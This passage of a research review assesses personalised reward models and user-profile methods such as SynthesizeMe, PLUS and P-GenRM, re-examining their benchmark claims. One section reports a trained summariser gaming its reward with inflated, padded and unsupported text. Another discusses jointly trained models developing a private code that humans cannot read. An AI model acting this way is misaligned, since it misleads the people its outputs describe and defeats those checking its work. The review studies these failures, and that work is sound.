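| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 72.2% | 67.6% | 78.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 54.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 72.9% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models do well on general questions but fall behind on specific ones. INF-ORM, the best reward model, falls behind mainly on the easy specific cases. It nearly matches the OpenAI models on medium cases and slightly beats them on hard ones. The easy cases are also a doubtful test of personalisation, because the preferred answer tends to be wordier. Another reward model scores several qualities separately, and its verbosity score alone picked the preferred answer in 84% of the easy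 specific cases.

The researchers also tested language models with no user information, and with notes retrieved from the user's stored data instead of the persona. The models were consistently more accurate with the persona, and about as accurate with retrieved notes as with no information. In one case, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat to recover after skiing. The search returned notes on a fat-loss diet but not on where the user lived.

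So models can apply a persona when some answers suit it better than others. But PersonaFeedback's labels record what annotators thought would suit a description, not what the people described chose, and most of the personas do not describe real people. In the OpinionQA test, such third-party guesses about real people were right only 63% of the time. PersonaFeedback tests how well models use a persona, so high scores on it are compatible with the small gains on PRISM.

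### Describing values instead of demographics

A persona can also describe what a person values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared such descriptions with demographics. A language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a profile of the values behind them. The researchers then fine-tuned a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, and trained further versions on demographics, on the raw past ratings, or on no information about the person. They tested all of them on people outside the training data. The information in a description is the drop in prediction error it brings:

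information = H(rating | question) − H(rating | question, description),

where H is the average of −log p, and p is the probability that the model gives to the rating the person actually chose.

The past ratings carried the most information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of it on the four largest datasets. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts political opinions well and demographics beat the profiles. Profiles and demographics together generally did better than either alone. PRISM, one of the two smaller datasets, has about 8,000 choices, and its results were too noisy to rank the methods with confidence.

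The researchers also grouped people by which of 100 value profiles best predicted their ratings. On toxicity ratings of chatbot conversations, two such groups kept 60% of the information in people's past ratings, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. These groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. This suggests that people form groups on some tasks, but that age, gender and race are poor predictors of which group a person belongs to.

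The comparison involves more than values and demographics, because the profile's writer had seen how the person rated other items. Sorensen and colleagues mention that one could ask people about their values directly, but wherever they had demographics to compare, they tested only inferred profiles. The advantage may come more from the past ratings than from describing values, so users' own descriptions of their values may not work as well as the inferred profiles.

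## Writing a profile from a few choices: SynthesizeMe

A language model can also write the description of a user from their past choices instead of from anything they have said about themselves. *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs* (2024) describes a forerunner of this approach, in which a model reads a user's history, writes a short profile, and uses it to complete a task for that user. Early tests suggested that simply asking for a profile might not work well enough, so the method guides the model with narrower questions, such as whether capitalisation, emoji, abbreviations or punctuation is the most distinctive feature of a user's tweets. Ryan and colleagues, who cite this example, object that such questions fix in advance what a profile can contain.

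SynthesizeMe builds a persona from a user's past choices, without fixed questions. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, a program tests the guesses on other choices by the same user, and the model writes the persona from the set of guesses that did best. The persona then goes into a prompt for an LLM judge, along with some of the user's past choices as demonstrations.

### The algorithm, step by step

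The paper illustrates the method with User 163 from PRISM, who asked "What do you think about abortion?" and chose between two answers. The method uses some of the user's pairs for learning and others, called validation pairs, for checking, as it does elsewhere on PersonalRewardBench.

**Guessing the reasons.** The model sees the question and both answers but not the user's choice, and it knows nothing about the user. Its instructions are to give one to three hypotheses about the user's preferences, which are allowed to be wrong, and then predict which answer the user chose. In one case, the model guessed that User 163 might value a more empathetic tone, and connected this with the second answer. The program keeps the pair and the model's reasoning if the prediction matches the user's real choice, and discards both if it doesn't.

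A correct prediction doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, since the model would pick the right answer half the time by guessing. The program therefore runs ten trials on random subsets of the learning pairs. After each trial i it gives the judge the surviving examples, Rᵢ, and measures how well the judge predicts the validation pairs. It keeps the best set:

R* = argmax over i = 1, …, 10 of accuracy(judge with Rᵢ; validation pairs).

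The model writes a persona, π, from R* in a single call. User 163's persona describes someone who values information, empathy and nuance and is probably curious and open-minded.

**Choosing demonstrations.** The program repeats the guessing for another ten trials with π in the prompt, and again keeps the examples that best help the judge predict the validation pairs. The settings also allow up to four past choices without reasoning.

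This takes a lot of computation for one user. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, of which about 11 are used for learning and four for checking, so the twenty trials can take about 300 calls to the model. Ryan and colleagues found that more trials improved accuracy, but stopped at ten to limit the running time.

A false explanation of the user's taste can easily pass the check on the validation pairs, because there are so few of them. The median Chatbot Arena user has one. If each trial has an even chance of predicting that pair correctly, about five of the ten trials will tie for best, and their scores give no basis for choosing among them. With four validation pairs, ten independent trials of random guessing would include at least one perfect score 48% of the time, since 1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

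The first round is also biased towards keeping typical choices. The model has no information about the user at that stage, so it tends to predict correctly when the user chose as most people would. It tends to miss unusual choices, which may reveal the most about the user, and the program drops them. Some can return later, either because the persona makes them predictable or because they are among the choices included without reasoning.

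### Optimising the prompt that writes the persona

Ryan and colleagues found the instructions for writing a persona, which the paper calls Θ, by automatic search. They used MIPROv2, an optimiser that rewrites a prompt's instructions and picks worked examples to go with them. It generated 20 candidate instructions and 20 candidate sets of example personas, and tried combinations of the two over 30 trials.

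The example personas describe PRISM users in the training group. The score for each combination comes from a separate group of users:

score(Θ) = average accuracy of the judge with personas written under Θ − average accuracy of the judge without them.

The researchers ran the search only on PRISM and reused the resulting prompts on Chatbot Arena. They searched for instructions that apply to all users, so the search does not have to be repeated for each new user.

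The search selects prompts only for accuracy, so it can settle on strange instructions. The prompt for Llama 3.1 8B instructs the model to imagine itself as a detective investigating "eerie and surreal events". The prompt for Llama 3.3 70B has a more serious flaw because it describes a particular sort of person, and few users will fit the whole description. It asks for a persona that reflects the user's interest in art, social justice and environmental issues, and that acknowledges their "struggles with pessimism and hopelessness".

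Some of this wording seems to end up in the personas. The paper prints the personas that ten models wrote for PRISM User 1118, whose conversations covered kale salad, a television series about a football club, and organised religion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona describes someone who wants "personalized and interactive responses", appreciates contemporary approaches, and cares about art and positive change. All of these details appear in the 70B prompt, and none of the other nine personas mentions art. Gemini probably received that prompt and copied parts of its description of someone else.

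### How much the judge improves

The table gives accuracy on PersonalRewardBench for judges built on three sizes of Llama. The memory baseline imitates ChatGPT's memory feature. A model notes up to five insights about the user from each past conversation, and the judge reads the whole list. In the rows marked "70B prompt", the smaller models wrote their personas using the instructions optimised for Llama 70B.

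| Added to the judge's prompt | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 54.23 | 53.70 | 56.69 | 51.65 | 52.80 | 54.35 |
| Memory | 52.29 | 58.10 | 57.57 | 50.86 | 54.17 | 54.20 |
| Demonstrations | 53.17 | 55.11 | 61.97 | 51.70 | 54.93 | 57.76 |
| Persona | 50.88 | 57.39 | 53.70 | 51.12 | 53.66 | 53.84 |
| Persona and demonstrations | 52.46 | 57.92 | 61.97 | 51.52 | 53.30 | 56.99 |
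| Persona, 70B prompt | 54.75 | 59.15 | | 52.21 | 54.95 | |
| Persona and demonstrations, 70B prompt | 54.75 | 61.62 | | 52.09 | 55.24 | |
| 95% interval | about ±4.1 | about ±4.1 | about ±4.0 | about ±1.3 | about ±1.2 | about ±1.2 |

On Chatbot Arena, the full method raises the 8B judge from 53.70% to 61.62% and the 70B judge from 56.69% to 61.97%. On PRISM, the 70B judge does best with demonstrations alone, at 57.76%, a gain of 3.4 points. The 3B judge barely improves on either dataset, and on PRISM it does better with the demographic prompt.

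The PRISM gain at 70B is well outside the margin of error. If the scores in each row were independent, the margin on a difference would be about ±1.8 points on PRISM and ±5.7 on Chatbot Arena, so on Arena the 8B gain of 7.9 points would exceed it and the 70B gain of 5.3 would not. Every row uses the same test pairs, which should make the margins smaller. But these are the best results among several variants, and picking the best after seeing the test scores overstates the method's gains.

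None of these gains equals the 4.4% in the paper's abstract. That figure matches the gap between 61.97% and the memory baseline's 57.57% for the 70B judge on Chatbot Arena, so it measures SynthesizeMe's gain over a judge that already has notes on the user. The gain over a judge with no user information is 5.3 points. The paper's other headline gain, 3.41% on PRISM, uses this plain judge as its baseline. Both of SynthesizeMe's winning scores come from a judge given demonstrations but no persona.

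Ryan and colleagues also report that SynthesizeMe beats earlier personalised reward models by up to 4.93 points. This holds for the 8B model on Chatbot Arena, where the best of three methods that represent users as numbers scored 56.69%. On PRISM, the smaller SynthesizeMe models did worse than VPL, one of those three methods. VPL scored 58.2% at 8B and 58.3% at 3B, which is 3 and 6 points above the best SynthesizeMe judge of the same size.

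### Personas or demonstrations?

Personas alone lowered accuracy in four of the six settings. The largest losses were on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points at 3B and 3.0 points at 70B, both within the margin of error. Personas also do not reliably help a judge that already has demonstrations. When each model used its own optimised prompt, adding a persona raised accuracy only for the 8B judge on Arena. It made no difference at 70B on Arena and lowered accuracy in the other four settings.

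The persona-writing prompt from the 70B model changes this for the smaller judges. With it, the 8B judge scores 6.5 points higher on Arena with a persona and demonstrations than with demonstrations alone, though the advantage on PRISM is only 0.3 points. The large gain on Arena is odd, because the 70B model gained nothing from the personas it wrote with the same prompt. A large model may be able to infer from the demonstrations whatever the persona would add. The 8B result may also be partly due to chance, since there are fewer than 300 test pairs.

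Ryan and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are crucial and state that the best configuration includes them in all six settings. Their table supports this for the 8B and 70B judges but not for the 3B judge, which scored highest on PRISM without demonstrations (52.21% against 52.09%) and scored 54.75% on Arena with or without them. They suggest that demonstrations contain subtleties that a persona leaves out, which is plausible because a summary has to omit some details. In the same experiments, the 70B judge's accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional context pair.

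Demonstrations could help simply because examples of any user's votes show a judge what the task is and what people on the site tend to like. A control with another user's demonstrations would separate this effect from personalisation, but the SynthesizeMe experiments have no such control. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which also gives LLM judges a person's past judgements, does include one. It scored predictions made with other people's demonstrations against the target person's choices. With a single demonstration, it hardly mattered whose it was. With more, a person's own demonstrations gave better predictions than other people's for 20 of 21 people on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. This supports the idea that demonstrations carry information about the individual, though PERSONAJUDGE used a different method and different users from SynthesizeMe.

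### The shared reward model still does better

A more serious objection is that a scalar reward model with no information about the user beats every SynthesizeMe judge by a wide margin. Adding personas to that model makes almost no difference.

| Scalar reward model | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, no user information | 69.01 | 68.31 | 71.48 | 61.66 | 64.29 | 63.50 |
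| With personas | 69.01 | 67.25 | 72.18 | 61.53 | 63.11 | 64.03 |
| With personas and demonstrations | 66.55 | 69.72 | 72.18 | 61.24 | 62.74 | 63.44 |
| 95% interval | about ±5.4 | about ±5.4 | about ±5.2 | about ±1.7 | about ±1.7 | about ±1.7 |

At 70B, the best SynthesizeMe judge is 9.5 points behind the shared model on Chatbot Arena and 5.7 behind on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues claim top performance on the benchmark for a reward model combined with personas, but its lead on Arena is 72.18% to 71.48%, a difference of two pairs out of about 284. They acknowledge that the improvements fall within the confidence intervals, and they recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for LLM judges.

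The scalar model may have been trained on too few examples with personas to learn how to use them. Only 18% of its training pairs from Chatbot Arena came with a SynthesizeMe prompt, because most users had too little data for one. On PRISM, though, the share was 59%, and personas still didn't help.

In reply, Ryan and colleagues point out that the shared model depended on thousands of preference pairs from the same source as the test, which a developer may not have. Where the data exist, they advise training a shared reward model first and adding personalisation afterwards. This reply is reasonable for a new product, or for a developer who can only send prompts to a commercial model, but it is less persuasive for an established chatbot. A company that has collected five or more choices from each of several thousand users already has enough pairs to train a shared model.

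A developer without training data could still use a ready-made reward model, and SynthesizeMe compares better against one. Cai and colleagues tested both on their own selection of PRISM users, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR (100 pairs per annotator) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward V2, a ready-made scalar model | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| SynthesizeMe judge, without fine-tuning | 63.7% | 66.5% |
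| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Shared reward model trained on the same data | 64.4% | 67.8% |

The judge beat the ready-made model on both datasets. Some or all of its lead may come from Llama itself, since Cai and colleagues didn't test the judge without a persona. The fine-tuned version only matched the shared model on average, and it was the weakest of the methods they compared for the worst-served users. The method was so slow that they tested it on a random quarter of each user's pairs.

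Ma and colleagues found a similarly small effect on Personalized RewardBench, after training both kinds of model on Chatbot Arena data. SynthesizeMe scored 60.0% on arts, 58.3% on lifestyle and 62.4% on society, which is 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5 points above a plain Bradley–Terry model. The intervals are about ±3 points. The benchmark is also poorly suited to SynthesizeMe because it has no past choices to learn from, so the researchers had to adapt the method.

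The least favourable result comes from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which used the judge for best-of-N sampling, picking one of 64 drafts. The test data, XRec, consist of texts tied to individual users of Amazon, Yelp and Google. SynthesizeMe's choices were barely better than random, capturing 1 to 2% of the possible improvement, and a judge without the persona did no worse. Drafts were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference text. Knowing that someone values clear and balanced information does little to predict their exact words, so the result is weak evidence about preferences between two chatbot answers. But it shows that a gain in pairwise accuracy on one benchmark need not carry over to choosing among many similar drafts.

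### Do the personas describe their users?

A persona might be worth having even if it adds little accuracy, because a user could read and correct it. That depends on whether the persona is true of the user. PRISM participants also stated what they wanted from a language model, so personas can be checked against those statements. Ryan and colleagues paired each user's statement with that user's own persona and with a randomly chosen user's persona. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona was a strong match, meaning that it fitted several of the stated preferences.

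Personas written by the 3B model were judged to match their users 26.5% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the 8B model and 56.1% for the 70B model. Random pairings matched 46 to 47% of the time at the two larger sizes, so the right persona's advantage was under 4 points at 8B and 9 to 10 points at 70B. Only the 70B result was statistically significant. Even at 70B, a match is weak evidence that a persona belongs to the user. If the persona is equally likely to belong to the user or to a stranger, a match raises the probability that it belongs to the user from 50% to about 55%.

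Ryan and colleagues call this reasonable overlap with users' actual preferences. The high rate for strangers suggests that much of the text would fit almost anyone. The personas of Chatbot Arena users fell into 13 clusters. The largest were analytical depth, structured information, curious learner, and accuracy and precision, each with more than 70 personas, while humour and playfulness had eight. Users' statements are often general too, so some of the overlap between strangers would remain even if every persona were accurate.

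The ten personas of User 1118 show how much a persona also depends on the model that writes it. Llama 3.3 70B described a person who likes detailed, practical information and enthusiastic language, while Gemini 2.5 Flash described one who wants concise, direct answers. A judge given Llama's persona would tend to favour longer answers than a judge given Gemini's. Both models worked from this user's choices, which evidently didn't make clear whether the user prefers long or short answers.

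In a talk on the paper, Mindstone's *SynthesizeMe*, the presenter said that structured formats such as JSON had proved too brittle because the relevant headings differ between users. The presenter also described personas as much more about values than layout, on the hypothesis that values are more stable. User 1118's personas only partly fit this description, since most of them focus on how direct, detailed or friendly an answer should be.

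### Moving the prompts to other models

Because the output is text, one model can write the prompt and another can judge with it. Ryan and colleagues tested different pairings and found that accuracy on PRISM depended mostly on the judge. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge, and even prompts written by Llama 3.2 3B improved its accuracy. A developer could therefore save money by using a small model to write the personas, or by using a large model to write them once and then running a cheaper judge. Results were less consistent on Chatbot Arena, where the 70B judge's accuracy varied a good deal depending on which model wrote the prompt.

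They also ran the whole method on seven models from outside the Llama family. Accuracy rose in 12 of 14 conditions.

| Judge | Arena, plain judge | Arena, change in points with SynthesizeMe | PRISM, plain judge | PRISM, change in points with SynthesizeMe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.41% | +0.42 | 55.14% | +0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.74% | +3.17 | 56.32% | +1.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.22% | +2.46 | 56.22% | +0.52 |
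| GPT-4o-mini | 59.86% | +1.94 | 56.07% | +2.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.20% | +1.41 | 56.97% | +0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.25% | −0.52 | 56.66% | +1.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.13% | −1.76 | 56.51% | +1.25 |

If the method had no effect and the 14 conditions were independent, 12 or more would show gains less than 1% of the time. The conditions aren't independent, because all the judges saw the same users and pairs, but the pattern still suggests a real benefit. The benefit is small, averaging 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 1.3 on PRISM, compared with 5.3 and 3.4 for the best variants with Llama 70B. The Qwen figures come from five runs per model, and three of those six gains were statistically significant. The GPT and Gemini figures come from single runs.

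Both losses are on Chatbot Arena with the two Gemini 2.5 judges, which were the most accurate there without SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google tuned these models on the public Arena data. If so, the models could already predict what Arena visitors tend to prefer, and adding a persona based on three or four choices could easily make them less accurate. The losses are also small enough to be chance, since 1.8 points is about five of the 284 test pairs. On PRISM, where the plain Gemini 2.5 judges had no such advantage, SynthesizeMe improved both, but they remained more than 3 points below the weakest shared reward model.

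## Training the profile writer and the reward model together: PLUS

SynthesizeMe searches for good prompts and examples but doesn't train the language model that writes the persona. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which does train the writer. A language model writes a short summary of a user, and a reward model uses the summary to predict the user's choices. Reinforcement learning rewards the language model for summaries that lead to better predictions, and the reward model trains on those summaries at the same time.

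### RLPF, a forerunner with a fixed predictor

The idea of scoring a summary by what it helps to predict was first tried on films, books and places. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, gave a small Google model, Gemini Nano-2, a list of up to 50 items that a user had rated, and had it write a summary of the user. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, read only the summary and picked the user's next item from four options. The reward for a summary s was

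r(s) = 1[prediction correct] + w · min(C, β(L − length of s)).

The first term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The second favours summaries shorter than a target length L, up to a cap C. Training also penalised the small model for departing from its original behaviour, while the larger model stayed frozen.

Predictions from the trained summaries were 13.4% better on average than those from the untrained model's summaries, and 12.4% better than those from the full list of items, which was almost four times as long. Wu and colleagues then gave the summaries to a different predictor, PaLM-2 S, in case training had tuned them specifically to Gemini. Its accuracy still rose, from 57.8% to 67.4% on films and from 68.9% to 73.4% on books, where chance is 25%.

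Fine-tuning Gemini 1.0 Pro directly to predict the next item was more accurate than using summaries, reaching 94%, but the fine-tuned model failed completely at other tasks. The summaries improved results in 16 of 19 tests on tasks or datasets not used in training.

### Two models that train on each other's output

PLUS replaces the frozen predictor with a reward model that learns to use the summaries. Every training pair includes a summary. This addresses a possible weakness of the scalar models that Ryan and colleagues gave personas to, since many of those models' training pairs had no persona.

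Write c for what the system knows about a user, usually two to four past choices, and z for the summary. The summariser π_θ writes z from c, and the reward model r_φ scores answers given z. If the user preferred y_A to y_B, the loss is

L(φ, θ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_A | z) − r_φ(x, y_B | z))], with z drawn from π_θ(· | c).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the summary added. The reward model can minimise it in the ordinary way. The summariser can't, because there is no correct summary to imitate and nobody can tell how useful a summary is until it is complete. It therefore learns by reinforcement, with a reward of zero for every word except the last, where it receives

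R(z) = log σ(r_φ(x, y_A | z) − r_φ(x, y_B | z)).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, the summary's reward is −0.31. The reward is −0.69 if the scores are equal and −1.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point lower.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of users' contexts, each with a new preference pair.
2. Have the summariser write a summary from each context.
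3. Score both answers with the current reward model and compute R(z).
4. Update the summariser so that summaries with better than expected rewards become more likely.
5. Update the reward model on the same pairs and summaries.

The main danger is that each model learns from the other while the other is changing. A summary that received a high reward before step 5 may receive a lower one afterwards, although nothing about the user has changed. Nam and colleagues update the summariser with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change a model. They chose it because it works well when several agents learn at once and each agent's rewards depend on the others.

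Two other failures are possible in principle. The reward model might learn early on to ignore the summary. Every summary would then earn the same reward on a given pair, leaving the summariser with no training signal. The two models might also develop a private code. For example, if the summariser always writes "likes concise answers" for cat lovers, the reward model can learn that the phrase means a cat lover. Such a code is harder to establish in RLPF, because its predictor is frozen and can't learn new meanings for words. PLUS penalises drift from the original summariser, which should discourage codes, but Nam and colleagues got better results on two datasets after reducing this penalty to 0.001.

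### What reinforcement learning adds

The clearest example of the effect of training comes from a version of the Pets dataset in which half the simulated users want to hear about cats and half about dogs. Before training, the summariser sometimes left out this preference. It described one user as someone who "prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes", which may well have been true but didn't help predict the user's next choice. After training, a typical summary describes a user "interested in information about cat behavior and properties" and not in dogs.

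The table shows the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model paired with a 3-billion-parameter summariser. The PRISM figures come from the published paper, and the others from an earlier draft.

| What the reward model knows about the user | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (shared reward model) | 44.1% | 58.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| User vector (VPL) | 100% | 58.4% | 55.3% | 60.4% |
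| Past choices, unsummarised | 100% | 59.6% | 57.3% | 60.1% |
| Summary by an untrained model | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.4% | 61.3% |
| Summary by PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| True or self-stated preferences | 100% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Test pairs | 194 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Reinforcement learning helps most on UF-P-2, which has two simulated users. Summaries written without this training barely improve on the shared model, while PLUS does as well as a model given each user's true preferences. On UF-P-4, which has four users, PLUS closes about half the gap between those two models. Pets is too easy to show whether the training helps, because copying the user's past choices into the prompt already gives a perfect score.

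(The shared model's 58% on UF-P-2 is odd, since it should score 50% there by construction. This test set must lack the original's balance, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues.)

Using a better summariser without joint training doesn't work as well. Nam and colleagues report that PLUS did 10% better than a reward model trained on summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. When they trained only the summariser and left the reward model fixed, accuracy was poor across datasets and models. So the reward model has to be trained to use the summaries, and on the UltraFeedback data the summariser also has to be trained to choose what goes in them.

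The paper's main claim is that PLUS improves on a shared reward model by 11 to 77%. These are relative improvements, so 11% matches a gain of about 6 points on UF-P-4 in the draft, from 56.3% to 62.5%, with a larger reward model. The 77% can only come from Pets, and since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the shared model must have scored 56.5% or less there. The draft claimed 126% on Pets because its shared model happened to score 44.1%. A shared model should get about half of these pairs right, so much of the difference between 77% and 126% may be due to chance on a small test set.

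On PRISM, which covers real users, PLUS scores 3.1 points higher than the shared model, a relative gain of 5%, and 1.6 points higher than untrained summaries. With 1,000 test pairs and a single training run, each accuracy has an interval of about ±3 points, so the 1.6-point gain could easily be chance. Another method that ignores who the user is, and estimates only how much opinions vary, scored 61.8%. For PRISM users absent from training, the shared model did better than PLUS.

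Asking people what they want worked about as well. A reward model given PRISM participants' own ratings of how much they cared about qualities such as factuality scored 62.6%. With both the ratings and past choices, PLUS scored 63.2% and the untrained summariser 63.4%, so reinforcement learning added nothing once users had stated their preferences.

### The 72% win rate with GPT-4o

Nam and colleagues also tested the summaries on models that had no part in the training. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer prompts from unseen PRISM users, with and without each user's summary. The answers written with the summary won 72% of the comparisons for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. The paper gives the number of comparisons as 906 in one place and 616 in another, but either is large enough to rule out chance.

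The judge of these answers was the reward model that takes users' self-stated ratings as input, not a person. It predicts the real choices of unseen PRISM users only 62.3% of the time. Even if every user had preferred the personalised answer, a judge that errs at random on 38% of pairs would have picked that answer only about 62% of the time, which is less than the reported win rate. So either these pairs were easier to judge than PRISM's, or the judge gives this style of answer a high score whoever the user is.

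Some of the answers suggest how that could happen. When asked about cuts to welfare benefits, GPT-4o wrote of "the importance you place on safety and constructive advice", which repeats the user's summary. An answer that mentions safety may score well with a judge whose prompt includes a safety rating, whether or not the user would like being told about their own values. Like SynthesizeMe, PLUS had no control with another user's summary to rule this out.

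The researchers also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as LLM judges of real PRISM choices, and here the labels do come from people.

| Type of conversation | GPT-4o alone | With summary | GPT-4.1 alone | With summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About values (277) | 65.7% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Controversial topics (307) | 52.2% | 73.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-4o's gains are well beyond that, but GPT-4.1's are not. GPT-4.1 with no summary does nearly as well as GPT-4o with one, which would make sense if the summaries mostly tell GPT-4o what people in general like, such as a balanced answer on a controversial topic, and GPT-4.1 can already predict that. Still, neither model had trained on PLUS summaries, so GPT-4o's improvement is evidence that the words in the summaries keep their ordinary meaning.

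### When the summariser games its reward

LinkedIn found that a summariser can raise its reward without describing the user any better. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise job seekers from their profiles, searches and past applications. A larger frozen model read the summary and predicted whether the person would apply for a particular job.

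The researchers tried three rewards. The first was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The second depended on the predictor's confidence:

R = (2y − 1)(log p(yes) − log p(no)),

where y is 1 if the person applied and 0 if not. The third had the predictor rank five jobs, and scored the ranking against what the person had done with each.

With the confidence reward, the summaries overemphasised trends in the person's activity and neglected the other sources. In the paper's example, which uses synthetic data, the ordinary summary describes a system administrator's experience with Linux and the Azure cloud service. The summary produced with the confidence reward reads more like an argument to the predictor than a description of a person. It includes little about skills, repeats that the member has applied for many similar jobs, and calls the member "highly relevant to any job description"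 in three fields.

Arora and colleagues explain that the summariser kept the facts that made the predictor most confident and dropped those that changed its confidence only slightly. The formula also rewards more confidence than the evidence supports. Suppose that people with a certain history apply for a certain kind of job 60% of the time. A summary that leads the predictor to predict 60% earns 0.08 on average, and one that leads it to predict 95% earns 0.59. PLUS's reward also uses log-probabilities but doesn't have this flaw. In the same example, it would average −0.67 for a prediction of 60% and −1.23 for 95%, so exaggerating would lower the summariser's reward.

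Switching to either of the other two rewards avoided the problem. Based on verdicts from OpenAI's o1 model, which people checked, the sources supported 84.7% of the content under the confidence reward, 89.5% under the right-or-wrong reward and 89% under the ranking reward. Conciseness scores were 75%, 94% and 96% respectively. The share of sources each summary used hardly differed, though, so the neglect of other sources is clearer in the example than in the averages.

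The summariser learned other ways to raise its reward, and these needed separate fixes. Its summaries grew longer and longer, since more text is more likely to contain something that helps the predictor. The researchers asked for two or three sentences and subtracted 0.00001 × (length − 150)² from the reward for summaries of over 150 tokens (words or parts of words). The penalty is 0.1 at 250 tokens and 0.9 at 450, almost as much as the reward for a correct prediction. The summariser also appended lists of jobs the person might like, some with little basis in the data. These lists always came in a new paragraph, so the researchers subtracted 1 from the reward for any summary with more than one paragraph.

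After these changes, the summaries improved LinkedIn's click predictor. Its AUC (the chance of ranking a clicked job above an unclicked one) was 0.743 with either the usual hand-made features or untrained summaries, and 0.769 with summaries trained on the right-or-wrong reward. In a two-week test on live traffic, job applications rose by 1.2%.

### Can a user still read and correct the profile?

Training for prediction often makes a profile more accurate, because true facts about a person usually help to predict what they do. RLPF did not reward factual accuracy, yet an automated judge found its summaries more factual than the untrained model's in 61 to 78% of comparisons. The untrained model sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that the user had never rated. The trained model still occasionally invented details. Longer summaries predicted better, but the judge rated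 their quality lower.

Training a profile writer for prediction also rewards plausible guesses, even when they are false. When LinkedIn's summariser had only a teacher's current role and education, it added skills in public speaking and Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues present this as a strength because it fills in a sparse profile. Such guesses may well help on average, but the profile is wrong for a teacher who lacks those skills. Twenty volunteers rated the accuracy of their own summaries at 4.05 out of 5, which is encouraging, but the group was small and all of them worked at LinkedIn.

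Developers can include factual accuracy in the reward. A second LinkedIn system (*Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, 2026) gives a summary no reward if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right, the reward depends on the summary's length and on another model's rating of how factual and relevant it is. An accurate summary of someone who then behaves unexpectedly therefore gets no reward. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, 2026) train profiles to work well with a recommender that represents users as numbers, and also reward profiles that let a language model pick the user's next purchase. They intend this second reward to keep the profile meaningful, but it checks whether a model can use the text, not whether the text is true. The same model writes the profile and picks the purchase, so the reward is a weak safeguard against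 profiles written in a code that only that model can interpret.

A profile can also be too vague for the user to correct. One PLUS summary of a PRISM user says that preferences "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which few people would disagree with. Another says the user wants several credible sources when comparing charities or asking about architecture, which the user could confirm or reject.

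Nam and colleagues suggest letting people read and edit their summaries, but they did not test this. Editing would work only if the reward model responds to a change as a person would expect, so that replacing "cats" with "dogs" reverses its predictions on Pets. If the summaries were written in a private code, an edit could do nothing or have an unrelated effect. Researchers could check this without recruiting users, by changing one claim at a time and measuring how the scores change.

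## Writing a persona and a rubric for each request: P-GenRM

SynthesizeMe and PLUS generate one description of each user and apply it to all of that user's requests. This works poorly when the same person wants different things in different situations. Zhang and colleagues, who built the reward model P-GenRM at Alibaba, give the example of someone who prefers brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. A profile based on both sets of choices might record a preference for moderate length, which suits neither situation.

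P-GenRM (a personalised generative reward model) is a language model that writes a new persona and a new rubric for each request. Its prompt contains the request, three of the user's past choices, and the two answers to compare. The model describes what this user probably wants in the present situation, lists criteria with weights that add up to 100%, and grades each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion. An answer's score is the weighted average of its grades:

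s(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + w_K g_K(y),

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k(y) is the grade of answer y on it. If helpfulness has a weight of 30%, an answer that earns a 9 for helpfulness instead of a 6 gains 0.9 points.

### One user's two rubrics

Zhang and colleagues print the model's analysis of two requests from one user, whom they say they did not cherry-pick. In this example, the prompt also included the user's stated preferences.

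| Criterion | "Can you recommend music?" | "Are people really responsible for their immoral actions?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
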